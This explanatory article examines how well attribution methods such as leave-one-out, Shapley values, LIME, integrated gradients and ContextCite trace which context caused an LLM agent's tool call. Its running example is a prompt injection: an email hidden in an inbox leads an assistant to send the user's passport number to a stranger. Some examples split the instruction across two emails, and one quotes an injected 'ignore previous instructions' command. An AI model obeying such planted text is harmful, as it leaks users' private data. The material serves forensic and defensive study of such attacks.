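# Do perturbation-based attribution methods show which context caused an LLM's tool call?

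## What it means for context to cause a tool call

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part contributed. For a large language model (LLM), the input is the context, which is all the text the model receives before it starts to write, and its parts can be sentences, messages or documents. Perturbation-based methods, such as occlusion, LIME and SHAP, delete or alter parts of the context and measure how the output's probability changes. Gradient methods compute how fast that probability changes as the numbers encoding the input change.

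Developers now want attribution scores for agents, which are LLM systems that use software tools to do things like send messages, move money and edit files. When an agent does something nobody asked for, someone has to find out which text caused it. How well a ranked list of context parts answers that question depends on what "caused" means.

### The agent loop

An LLM on its own only produces text, so a tool call is structured text that names a function and its arguments. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the model emits the call and the surrounding system, which holds the function code and the credentials, executes it.

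The process runs in rounds, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain. The software assembles a context from the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved memory and the list of available tools. The model then writes its output one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The software parses that output into an action, runs it, and adds the result to the material for the next context. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a defence for agents, write the context at step *t* as

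$$H_t = (T_u,\ A_{1:t-1},\ O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A$ the agent's past actions and $O$ the results that came back. The model samples its next action given $H_t$, and the loop stops when an output contains no call. The ordered record of messages, reasoning, calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

For example, an email assistant might have two tools, `read_inbox` and `send_email`. Its user types "Summarise my inbox." The assistant calls `read_inbox` and gets back three messages: a colleague's note about a meeting, a travel agency's booking confirmation that includes the user's nine-digit passport number, and a stranger's message. One line in the stranger's message tells the assistant to send the passport number to an outside address before doing anything else. The assistant obeys and calls `send_email`. He and colleagues use a very similar case to introduce prompt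 injection, in which someone plants text in outside content and an agent obeys it as if it were an instruction.

When the model calls `send_email`, its context contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the earlier call and the three emails. Each of these, or a single sentence within one, can be a component, the unit that receives a score. This case is useful because, although most people would immediately blame the stranger's email, some reasonable ways of scoring it assign much of the blame to other parts of the context.

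### The probability of a recorded call

At every position, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software often picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same context can therefore lead to different calls on different runs. A recorded call is one of these possible calls, and a component of the context can make it more or less likely.

The probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the context and on the tokens already written:

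$$p(\text{call} \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{context},\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of any LLM response this way. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They can compute it without generating new text by feeding the context and the recorded call to the model and reading off the probability at each position. They then do the same with an altered context and compare the results.

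The sum weights all tokens equally, so changes in a tool call's arguments can outweigh a change in which function is called. Suppose that removing one component lowers the probability of the function name `send_email`, counted as one token, from 0.9 to 0.1. This reverses the agent's choice and lowers the log-probability by 2.2. Removing the booking confirmation instead would make the model guess each digit of the passport number, which it had predicted with near certainty. At roughly one in ten per digit, nine digits lower the log-probability by about 20.7. Yet the choice of function may not have changed, since the assistant might still email the stranger with an invented number. Even forty argument tokens that each slip in probability from 0.97 to 0.90 lower the log-probability by 3.0 in total, more than the reversal of the function name.

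Surprisal (the negative log-probability) is unevenly spread across the tokens of a long output even before any context is deleted. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) reports that in 658 final outputs of software agents, the least probable quarter of the tokens carried a median 72% of the total surprisal. Those outputs were code patches, and the figure describes the level of surprisal, not how much it changes when context is deleted. Still, a few tokens can dominate the total, and they may not be the ones that name the function.

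Two methods partly address this problem. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), another defence against prompt injection, divides the change in log-probability by the number of tokens. This makes short and long calls comparable, but within a single call the nine digits still outweigh the function name by the same ratio. Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a more precise option, which lets the user score a chosen span of the output, such as the function name alone or the recipient alone, given everything written before it.

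For some models, the decision to call a tool comes even earlier. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, an open model that begins every tool call with a special marker token. Whether the model produces that token first determines whether it calls a tool, before any function name or argument appears. The researchers built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in the request's verb, and kept pairs in which changing a verb like "write" to one like "discuss" switched the model from calling a tool to answering in text. So it makes sense to ask separately what led the model to call a tool, to choose this function, and to choose these arguments.

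How much the choice of summary matters depends on its use. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested token probabilities as a warning sign for wrong calls. Across eight models and a mix of tasks, the plain sum separated right from wrong calls with a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over tokens scored 0.71 and the single least certain token 0.72. The sum therefore compares well with the other two for predicting errors, but attribution is a harder use because it aims to identify which component changed which part of the call.

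Ye and colleagues also point out that the same call can be written in several ways, with extra spaces or with its arguments in a different order. The probability of the recorded string is therefore lower than the probability of the action. Deleting a component can make the recorded string very unlikely even when the assistant still sends much the same email in different words.

### Several things "cause" can mean

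A component is necessary for a call if the call becomes unlikely without it, and sufficient if it makes the call likely on its own. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both for individual sentences, by removing the sentence and by keeping only the sentence, and adds the two results. A component can easily have one property without the other. If two emails in the inbox carry the same planted instruction, deleting either one doesn't prevent the call, so neither looks necessary, although each is sufficient. The booking confirmation and the stranger's email are both necessary for the exact call, but neither is sufficient.

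Testing for necessity also picks out background conditions that don't explain a particular call. Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B almost stopped calling tools when they removed the format template, the part of the prompt that shows how to write a call. With only the template, and no tool descriptions or role instructions, the probability of a call was close to one whether or not the request's wording invited a tool. Under a deletion test, such a template is a strong cause of every call an agent makes. But an investigator looking into the leaked passport number would not name it as the cause, just as a fire report would not name oxygen. The investigator wants to know why the assistant sent an email *rather than* writing a summary, when it could do either. Kim and colleagues account for this contrast by scoring only the user's request and the untrusted tool results, and treating the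 system prompt and tool descriptions as fixed background.

Context can also supply an argument for a tool call without supplying the decision to act. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without stating her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool, so the tool's result has to influence the transfer even though the user chose Alice. The researchers tested a deletion-based score on 24 matched cases in which a required value came either from the user or from a legitimate tool, with the action and its authorisation unchanged. Moving the value to the tool made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases, under both scoring models. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than swapping in an unauthorised action did, although with one of the models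 this held in only 14 of the 24 cases. The score tracked influence correctly, but it would be a mistake to use it to judge who authorised the transfer.

Attackers can exploit either route. He et al. distinguish hijacks that need an extra tool from hijacks that only change the arguments of a tool the task already uses. The inbox case is the first type because summarising does not require `send_email`. If the user had asked for a reply to every message, the task itself would have required `send_email`, and the attack would have shown only in the recipient and body, so scoring the function name alone would miss it.

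A component can also act through what the agent writes or does afterwards. Suppose the assistant reads the inbox and then writes in its reasoning that the passport number must go out before the summary. If the stranger's email is later deleted but that reasoning stays in the context, the call may be about as probable as before, because the reasoning now contains the instruction. Kim and colleagues encountered this problem when designing CausalArmor. The system cleans the injected text and also blanks out the reasoning that came after it, since the agent could otherwise resume the attack from that reasoning.

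Deleting text while holding the rest of the trajectory fixed measures the text's direct effect. The total effect also includes the influence of every later step that the text helped bring about, so measuring it requires re-running the agent from the point of change. He et al. keep past actions fixed so that harmless differences in planning do not accumulate and obscure the comparison. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, re-runs the agent instead, because the agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step that executes it. However, re-running from an early, irrelevant step also resamples the later step that mattered, so the early step shows an effect too.

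### Influence and support

Text can support an output without having influenced it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports what the model wrote and contributive if it helped cause the output. They used these terms to distinguish citations from training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the distinction to context, with the example of a model that misreads a fact and writes something false. A search for support finds nothing in the context, but a search for influence should find the misread fact.

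With tool calls, it is easier to make the opposite error, which is to credit context that fits the call but didn't influence it. Suppose the inbox also held a genuine request from an airline for the user's passport number. Anyone reading the log would think this request explained why the agent sent an email containing the number. But if deleting the request leaves the call exactly as probable as before, the request doesn't explain what the model did. Likewise, a passage that the agent cites for its action may fit the action perfectly and have played no part in it.

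### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) set out the standard distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two differ widely. GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job a hundred times, and picked the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character. With the candidates' genders swapped and nothing else changed, it picked the woman, now the other candidate, in 70% of trials, and no explanation in either round mentioned gender.

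Those explanations were in words, but a column of attribution scores can go wrong in the same way, and it looks more like a measurement. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness by eye, because doing so requires knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. They also note that scoring each part of the input separately assumes that the parts contribute independently. This assumption does not hold for the inbox with two copies of the same instruction. They advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

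Measuring faithfulness remains a problem. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that many tests of written explanations check only whether a model's outputs agree with each other, not what happened inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because each test relies on its own assumptions and results vary between tasks and models.

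For tool calls, researchers use four stand-ins for the truth:

- Further deletions check whether removing the top-scoring components lowers the output's probability more than removing others does, a natural test for Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, who define influence as the effect of removal in the first place.
- Human labels record which sentences people believe drove the call, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they measure plausibility.
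- Planted causes come from cases that researchers build around a known answer, like Shah's synthetic runs with one pivotal step, and they are as informative as the built case is realistic.
- Re-running the agent after a change shows how often the outcome still occurs, at the cost of many runs and with the agent's own randomness mixed into the result.

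## One tool call scored by hand with five kinds of method

To work through the main attribution methods by hand, suppose the assistant's inbox holds only two emails, A and B, and the rest of the context stays fixed. The output to explain is the probability that the assistant chooses `send_email`, whatever arguments it writes. Let $v(S)$ be that probability when $S$ is the set of emails left in the inbox. The other emails are removed, so the baseline is deletion.

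In case 1, the inbox contains two copies of the same planted instruction, and either copy alone is enough to cause the call. In case 2, an attacker has split the instruction between the emails, and the assistant makes the call only if it reads both halves.

| Emails in the context | Case 1: either suffices | Case 2: both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B only | 0.90 | 0.05 |
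| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The agent's log looks much the same in both cases, with two emails followed by a call that had a probability of 0.95. But deleting one email stops the attack in case 2 and hardly affects it in case 1.

### Deleting emails and adding them

Leave-one-out compares the full context with the context minus one component. With $N$ as the set of all components,

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

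Each email scores 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 in case 1 and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 in case 2. These scores correctly predict the effect of deleting an email, but they would mislead an investigator who took 0.05 to mean that an email hardly mattered, because both emails that carry the attack in case 1 get that score.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text in the context states the date, and another is an injected command to ignore previous instructions and output that same date. Leave-one-out can miss both texts. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams where every LLM agent has an identical clone.

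Switching to logarithms doesn't help. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines the score as a drop in log-probability, which gives each email about 0.05 in case 1 and 2.94 in case 2. The paper then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total to get shares. Each email gets 50% in both cases, which hides how small the scores were in case 1, the only warning sign there.

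Another approach is to start without the emails and add them one at a time. Each email's score is the rise in probability when it goes in:

$$\text{Add}_i = v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the set of emails added before $i$. Adding A and then B gives A 0.85 and B 0.05 in case 1, and A 0 and B 0.90 in case 2. These scores sum to 0.90, the whole rise from neither email to both, whereas the leave-one-out scores sum to 0.10 in case 1 and 1.80 in case 2. The drawback is that the result depends on the order. Adding B first swaps the two scores, even though the emails have the same effect on the model.

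Adding each email separately to an empty inbox removes the dependence on order. Each email scores 0.85 in case 1 and 0 in case 2, so this method finds redundant causes but misses components that work only together. Wang and colleagues illustrate such a miss by asking whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie, but neither alone makes the right answer likely.

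### The Shapley value

The Shapley value averages a component's contribution over all orders in which the components could go in:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right] = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The first form averages over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ of the $n$ components. The second groups the orders by the set $S$ that comes before component $i$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly this set comes before $i$ in a random order. Two emails have only two orders, so A scores (0.85 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45 in case 1 and (0 + 0.90)/2 = 0.45 in case 2. B also scores 0.45 in both cases.

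Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the conditions that single out this average:

- The scores sum to the total change in the output.
- Interchangeable components get equal scores.
- A component that never changes the output gets zero.
- If the output is a sum of two parts, each score is the sum of the scores for the parts.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula meets all four conditions. For the two emails, the first two conditions alone require an equal split of 0.90, or 0.45 each. The Shapley value therefore gives the same scores in both cases, as does any other method that meets those two conditions.

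An exact calculation needs the probability for every subset of components. Twenty components have more than a million subsets, so researchers usually score only a sample, which adds error.

### A linear fit

LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the LLM's outputs on altered contexts. Each context $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which components are present, and the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} k(z)\Big(v(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

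The function $k$ sets how much each context counts, and contexts that resemble the original usually count more. The last term pushes small weights to zero, which keeps the list of causes short. The remaining weights $w_i$ are the attribution scores.

With all four contexts, equal weighting and no penalty, the fit gives each email 0.45 in both cases. The fit is poor in both, and the errors have opposite signs. In case 1 the surrogate is $0.25 + 0.45z_A + 0.45z_B$, which predicts an impossible probability of 1.15 when both emails are present. In case 2 it is $-0.175 + 0.45z_A + 0.45z_B$, which predicts 0.725 instead of 0.95. The errors distinguish the two cases, but a ranked list of weights omits them.

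The choice of $k$ also changes the scores. If each missing email halves a context's weight, the scores become 0.32 in case 1 and 0.60 in case 2. They move towards leave-one-out because the fit gives more weight to contexts close to the full one. KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP methods, weights contexts so that the fit gives the exact Shapley value if it covers every context and has no penalty. Equal weighting does the same for two components, but generally not for three or more.

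### Plain and integrated gradients

Gradient attribution needs inputs that can change by small amounts. An LLM converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the plain gradient $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output $f$ changes with one of those numbers. Integrated gradients average this rate along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

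$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

Since an email is either present or absent, a calculation by hand has to invent something in between. Let $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 1, be the degrees to which A and B are present. The multilinear interpolation averages the four known probabilities as if each email were present with that chance:

$$f(a,b) = (1-a)(1-b)\,v(\varnothing) + a(1-b)\,v(A) + (1-a)b\,v(B) + ab\,v(AB)$$

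This comes to $0.05 + 0.85a + 0.85b - 0.80ab$ in case 1 and $0.05 + 0.90ab$ in case 2. With both emails fully present, the gradient for A is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 in case 1 and 0.90 in case 2, the same as leave-one-out. Along the path from no emails to both, $a$ and $b$ both equal $t$, and integrated gradients match the Shapley value:

$$\int_0^1 (0.85 - 0.80t)\,dt = 0.45 \qquad \int_0^1 0.90t\,dt = 0.45$$

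Both matches hold for any number of components. The second holds because giving every component a uniformly random arrival time between 0 and 1 puts the components in a random order. If component $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $t$, just as at point $t$ on the path. Averaging over $t$ is therefore the same as averaging over random orders.

The scores also depend on where the path starts. Sarpong and Commey apply the method to $x_1x_2$, which has the same form as case 2, and each input gets half the credit. When they start the path with the first input already at 1, the second gets all the credit. Likewise, in case 2, email B gets all the credit for the call if the path starts from an inbox that already contains email A.

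In a real LLM, however, a path from a blank baseline to an email passes through embeddings that correspond to no text, and the model's output there may look nothing like the interpolation. The plain gradient can also make an important input look almost irrelevant when the output has levelled off. In Sarpong and Commey's example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients both give 0.993. Scoring a whole passage also requires combining its tokens' gradients. Wang and colleagues added up their absolute sizes, which discards the sign, and found the results too noisy to compete with perturbation methods.

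### Why correct scores differ

| Method | What it measures | Case 1: A, B | Case 2: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Drop when one email is missing | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Adding A, then B | Rise at each step | 0.85, 0.05 | 0, 0.90 |
| Shapley value | Average rise over both orders | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Linear fit, equal weighting | Weight in the best linear surrogate | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |
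| Plain gradient, interpolated | Rate of change with both emails present | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients, interpolated | Average rate of change from neither email to both | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |

None of these numbers is a mistake. They differ because the emails interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is there. The size of the interaction is

$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

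which is −0.80 in case 1 and +0.90 in case 2. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, prove that if several methods of this kind remove components in the same way, their scores differ only through interaction terms. Adding a component to an empty context leaves interactions out, the Shapley value includes part of them, and leave-one-out includes them fully. For email A these three scores are 0.85, 0.45 and 0.05 in case 1, and 0, 0.45 and 0.90 in case 2, so each step is half the interaction. Without interaction, all three would agree.

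Reporting the interaction alongside the Shapley values would therefore distinguish the two cases. With two emails, this takes no extra model evaluations, but a context with 200 components has 19,900 pairs, not counting larger groups.

Some researchers think that redundant components should score low. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a component by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. They argue that crediting every copy of an instruction falsely suggests that several independent sources supported the action. In their example, one person tells a walker to turn left, a second repeats the advice, a third contradicts it, and the walker turns left. They want the first person to get most of the credit and the second almost none.

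Their formula doesn't do this, because it treats the two matching pieces of advice alike, and they prove that exact duplicates get zero each. A method needs an order to credit only the first copy, as with the 0.85 and 0.05 above. It is reasonable to worry about counting copies as independent evidence, but two zeros would be little help to someone looking for a planted instruction that appears twice.

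### The disagreement problem

The best-known study of conflicting scores predates LLM agents. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

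The researchers turned these criteria into six measures of agreement and compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on two tabular datasets, a dataset of news sentences and a dataset of images. For a neural network that predicted criminal reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On the news sentences, for most pairs of methods, less than a tenth of the top 11 words appeared at the same rank in both lists.

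That last measure is strict, because a word that moves from third place to fourth counts as a mismatch. On the same task, LIME's overall rankings had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with those of other methods, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement also varied greatly with the unit being scored. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

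Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found similar conflicts on DistilBERT, a small language model with the same basic architecture as today's LLMs. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which compares how two methods order every pair of words. Across five text datasets, the correlation was 0.11 to 0.29 between LIME and integrated gradients, and 0.39 to 0.55 between integrated gradients and a SHAP variant built on them. This suggests that methods can agree because they share computations. Neely, Schouten and colleagues argue against treating agreement as evidence that a method is valid. The two-email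 example supports their argument, because the Shapley value and the linear fit agree perfectly but neither shows what deleting an email would do.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) traces most disagreement to differences in what the methods measure rather than how well they measure it. Koenen and Wright trained a network on simulated data in which the output was a sum of separate effects, so they knew each feature's true effect. One feature averaged 2 and added its value to the output. Its plain gradient was always about 1, because the output rises by one for each unit of the feature. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gave about 2 on average, which is the feature's contribution compared with a value of zero. Integrated gradients with the average as baseline gave scores centred on zero, because a typical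 value differs little from the average.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from such cases that before reporting that two methods disagree, a researcher should check that both explain the same output and score the same units, then compare their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature. The researcher should next run the methods with a larger budget to see whether the gap is just sampling error. For a tool call, this rules out comparing sentence scores for the log-probability of the whole call with email scores for the function name, because the comparison would reveal nothing about the model even if both sets of scores were exact.

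They also state a stricter principle, under which a disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same distribution of altered inputs as well. This seems too strong. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value use different sets of contexts, yet Herbinger and colleagues' result implies that the gap between 0.05 and 0.45 in case 1 comes entirely from interaction. That gap is informative because it shows that the two emails are partly redundant in their effect on the model.

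### What a score alone can establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from the scores of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

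Suppose a user sees a feature's score and wants to know how the output responds to small changes in that feature, for example whether it rises or falls. For any test based on the score alone,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Each is measured for the model where it is lowest. Random guessing does equally well on these measures. The proof shows that any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input, because the baseline also includes values further away, where the model's output can offset that behaviour. Two models can therefore have identical SHAP scores for a feature even though raising the feature's value increases one model's output and decreases the other's.

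The theorem applies only if the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, where most methods give the right answer. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the feature must be continuous or at least take more than a few values. An email that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem does not directly cover scores based on deletion. It comes closer to covering integrated gradients over embeddings. Still, the two emails show a similar failure, because a Shapley value of 0.45 is compatible with a drop of either 0.05 or 0.90 when A is missing.

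The worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether scores predicted how much, and in which direction, the output would respond to small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

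In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related result for tabular data by asking what a user must already know about the model. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on other inputs. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small. In the email example, it would help to know that A and B don't interact, because 0.45 would then be exactly the drop from deleting either one.

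Someone without such knowledge can query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In their example, reliably detecting whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten continuous features takes about 20,000 evaluations. But finding out whether `send_email` would have become unlikely without email A takes only one additional evaluation, with A removed from the context.

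## ContextCite: LIME applied to passages in a prompt

The linear fit to the two emails used all four possible inboxes, but a fit to a context of 98 sentences can use only a tiny sample of its subsets. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) adapts LIME to this problem, and later studies often use it for comparison.

### From random deletions to scores

The method has six steps:

1. Split the context into components, usually sentences. The user's question stays fixed.
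2. Draw a random subset, keeping each component with probability 1/2, and join what remains into a shorter context.
3. Feed the model this context, the question and the original response, and record the probability $p$ of that response.
4. Convert $p$ to a logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, at least 32 times in the published experiments, and fit a linear surrogate to the logits with Lasso, a regression that penalises non-zero weights.
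6. Read the weights as attribution scores.

This is the LIME fit from the two-email example, with logits in place of probabilities and equal weight for every altered context.

A linear surrogate can predict values outside the range 0 to 1, which is why the earlier fit to two redundant emails predicted an impossible probability of 1.15. Logits can take any value, and refitting the same example to them lowers that prediction to 0.98. But each email now scores 2.94 both when either one is enough to trigger the call and when both are required, so fitting to logits doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

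The logit also changes which effects look large. When $p$ is small, the logit is almost equal to the log-probability, so the digits of the passport number still dominate the score of a whole tool call. When $p$ is close to 1, the logit magnifies small differences in $p$, so a sentence that raises the probability of `send_email` from 0.99 to 0.999 gets as much credit as one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.91.

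Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The 32 passes can run in parallel, and the same passes can be used to score every part of a tool call, so scoring the parts separately takes almost no extra compute. The method needs token probabilities, which *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) identifies as a drawback. Providers of closed models may not supply them.

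ContextCite drops half the sentences on average, so nearly every sample from a 98-sentence context contains between 39 and 59 of them. Unlike plain LIME, it doesn't give more weight to samples closer to the full context. Its scores therefore describe a sentence's effect when about half the context is missing, whereas an investigator usually wants to know what would change if one item were removed from the full context. If five emails carry the same instruction, deleting one from the full inbox changes almost nothing. In the random samples, a given copy matters only when the other four are missing, which happens one time in 16, so each copy gets roughly a sixteenth of the credit that a lone instruction would get, and the Lasso penalty may shrink that to zero.

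### Why 32 deletions can be enough

With 98 weights to fit and 32 measurements, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the data exactly. The Lasso penalty favours sets in which most weights are zero, which gives the right answer if most sentences have no effect.

If a single sentence decides the response, the response's probability is high in exactly the samples that contain that sentence. An unrelated sentence has a one in 16,384 chance of having the same pattern of presence and absence over 14 samples, so a mix-up is unlikely even among 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a general statistical result that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of components and $k$ is the number that matter. Going from 98 sentences to 980 raises the number of samples by only half, but doubling $k$ doubles it.

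ContextCite gives an example in which Llama-3-8B uses a 98-sentence context to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences account for most of the response, and on the logit scale, the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects. To see whether so few sentences usually matter, the researchers took 1,000 examples each from a set of news articles and a set of questions about Wikipedia pages. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. The count was usually small, even for long contexts. However, they deleted one sentence at a time, so redundant sentences would not have counted.

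The sparsity assumption fails when the output depends on many components. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead of sentences, the surrogate predicted the effects of deletions less accurately. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many words, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

A small set of samples can also miss a combination. If an attacker splits an instruction into five parts and the agent acts only when it reads all five, an average of one sample in 32 contains the whole instruction. A run with 32 samples has a 36% chance of including no such sample. The call is then improbable in every sample, so the regression has almost nothing to attribute.

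Even with unlimited samples, one weight per component can't capture interactions between components. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, measured how much this matters by running all 8,192 versions of a small prompt. The prompt asked for 3+2 and could include at most one of seven instructions and any of ten worked sums, five of them wrong. One weight per part explained 72% of the variation in the right answer's score for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding interactions among up to four worked sums raised these figures to about 85% and 80%. Two wrong sums together usually lowered the score less than their separate weights implied, which is a mild form of the redundancy between the two emails.

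A passage can also be redundant because the model learned its content in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares scores before and after researchers trained models on some of the passages in the context. ContextCite's scores shifted downwards, and the overlap between its rankings before and after was only 0.39 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. If the model would have given the same answer without a passage, a low score is correct about the passage's influence, but the paper treats the shift as a failure because the passages still support the answer. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already learned its content, which deleting the passage from the prompt doesn't remove.

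Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that surrogate methods have no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when passages interact. Their algorithm estimates all leave-one-out scores to within a chosen error, and the number of evaluations it needs doesn't grow with the length of the context. This guarantee holds only if higher-order effects, including interactions among many components, shrink quickly. They tested the algorithm on one question to Llama-3.2-1B with 12 passages, and call it a proof of concept. The algorithm would reduce the computation leave-one-out needs on long contexts, but it wouldn't help leave-one-out detect redundant emails.

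### How well ContextCite predicts deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of faithfulness. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring components:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without its top } k)$$

where $R$ is the response and $C$ the context. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list of scores. The researcher draws new random subsets, adds up the scores of the components in each, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. A value of 1 means that the scores put all the subsets in the right order.

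The main experiments covered Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about a Wikipedia article, HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail contains news articles to summarize. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and more deletions could improve it further. At $k = 1$ it could at best tie with leave-one-out, which directly measures the drop from removing one sentence. The number of deletions ContextCite saves over leave-one-out depends on the length of the context. Articles average 166 sentences in TyDi QA but 32 in CNN DailyMail, so for a typical news article leave-one-out also needs 32 deletions.

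*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gives exact figures from a new test on the same three datasets. It compares ContextCite with three other methods, including AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out.

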